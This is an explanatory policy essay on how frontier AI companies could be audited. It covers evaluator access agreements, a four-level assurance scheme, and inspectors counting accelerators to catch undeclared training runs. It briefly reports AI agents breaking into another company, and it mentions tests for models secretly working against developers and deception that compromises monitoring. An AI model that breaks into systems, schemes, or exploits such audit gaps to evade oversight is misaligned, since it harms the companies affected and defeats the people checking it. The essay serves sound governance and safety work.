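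OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will have a team of six for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the strict publication rules Apollo must follow. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

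Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral source. But thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also concludes that they fall short of the promised employee-level access.

A company can influence an evaluator by limiting its access as well as through money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an AI company would find it hard to threaten its income but could still limit what it sees. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little access, information and time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave three outside researchers two days on site, later extended to six. The researchers had so much material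 to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

None of these schemes, as publicly described, gives anyone a right to enter a data centre. This hardly matters for examining a training run, because an evaluator with an employee's login can probably learn more about the run than an inspector standing beside the racks. But the login covers only the systems the company has chosen to show, so the evaluator is unlikely to find a hall of accelerators the company has not declared.

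### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed plans for private auditing, gives site visits a defined role. It proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
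|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and a few internal documents | Intentional concealment, undisclosed training runs | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Also records of how the company allocates computing, and samples of its training logs | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Any model, system or decision, with detailed computing accounts | Deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
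| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, sample hardware, and sites at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the lower levels take more of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, for example, they assume that the records they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A level 2 audit is enough to catch carelessness and may suffice for a company whose main problem is haste. It would not reassure a rival government, which might insist on a level 4 audit, which includes site inspections.

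Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that evaluate AI companies, and that field has an interest in what they recommend.

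The scheme's rules on independence are stricter where the stakes are higher. From level 3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat reform. According to the plan, governments will probably have to take part at level 4 to provide legitimacy, enforcement and access to secret information. A contract could allow a private auditor to visit a site at short notice, but a company that wanted to hide something could break the contract and refuse entry. An official with a warrant would have a better chance of getting in.

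Levels 2 and 3 also depend on computing records that cover every accelerator the company has, and private auditors are poorly placed to check that. An air or fire inspector could help to confirm it, and would cost far less than an audit. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year and works 150 field days, a five-day count of accelerators costs about $8,300.

### Combining general inspectors with an AI institute

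A mixed design gives each task to the people best able to do it. General inspectors confirm where the sites are, how much power they use and how many accelerators they hold. Specialists from a government AI institute examine the computing records and test the models. The United States and Britain already have such institutes, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both.

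The specialists would depend heavily on the count. Suppose the developer at the example site declares 50,000 accelerators but really has 52,000. The undeclared 2,000 provide 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, enough for a training run of 10^25 operations. The specialists could account for every hour on the declared accelerators and still miss the run. A general inspector who checked 300 rack positions at random would almost certainly find the extra accelerators, because the chance of missing all 2,000 is about 1 in 130,000:

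(50,000 ÷ 52,000)^300 ≈ 0.000008

The calculation assumes that the inspector can reach every rack on the site, so it does not cover a hidden room.

Private auditors could then concentrate on the company's safety practices, which neither group of officials would cover fully. A levy on developers could pay for the audits, and the institute could assign an auditor to each developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest a minimum of $1 million for a level 2 audit. At that price, auditing each of the accord's six signatories once a year would cost about $6 million.

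The mixed design would fail if the institute had no legal powers. Under a voluntary agreement, a company could stop cooperating as soon as the count led to awkward questions. The general inspectors would then have an accurate count but no computing records to compare it with.

The arrangement could also fail when one group passes a finding to the other. The export-control bureau sometimes took no action for months after a company had refused a check, and two agencies can lose a finding more easily than one. A law could set a deadline, such as ten working days, for the institute to respond to a discrepancy in the count, and name the official responsible. The institute should also be able to send a general inspector back to the site.

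The specialists might not be skilled enough, or might not stay. They would read records from systems that the developer designed and could change every week, and the developer could offer them a much higher salary. If the institute had five people who understood the logs and three left for AI companies, it would soon rely on the developer's explanations, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. Longer waiting periods before officials can join a company they have inspected would help a little, but might make the job harder to fill.

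Technology will not remove the need for these specialists soon. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that record operations, but Ansari considers them a weak check on a dishonest company because its engineers can access them through the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even if chip makers had started in early 2026, most inspectors would be working from companies' logs until at least late 2031.

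Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the results of model tests are often a poor guide to how a model will behave outside the test conditions. A government could therefore run the mixed design well, with an honest count and complete records, and still approve a dangerous model. The greater risk is that officials would present the count as proof of safety because they could measure it most accurately.

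CAISI's place in the Commerce Department would create a conflict of interest, because the department would also be promoting the exports of the companies CAISI checked. Moving it would take time and might only replace one conflict with another, since the Energy Department hosts AI data centres on its land and the Defense Department buys AI models. Congress could give the institute some protection in any department by giving its director a fixed term and a duty to publish results. Without these safeguards, a developer with friends in the department might get an unwelcome finding delayed until its next model was already on sale.
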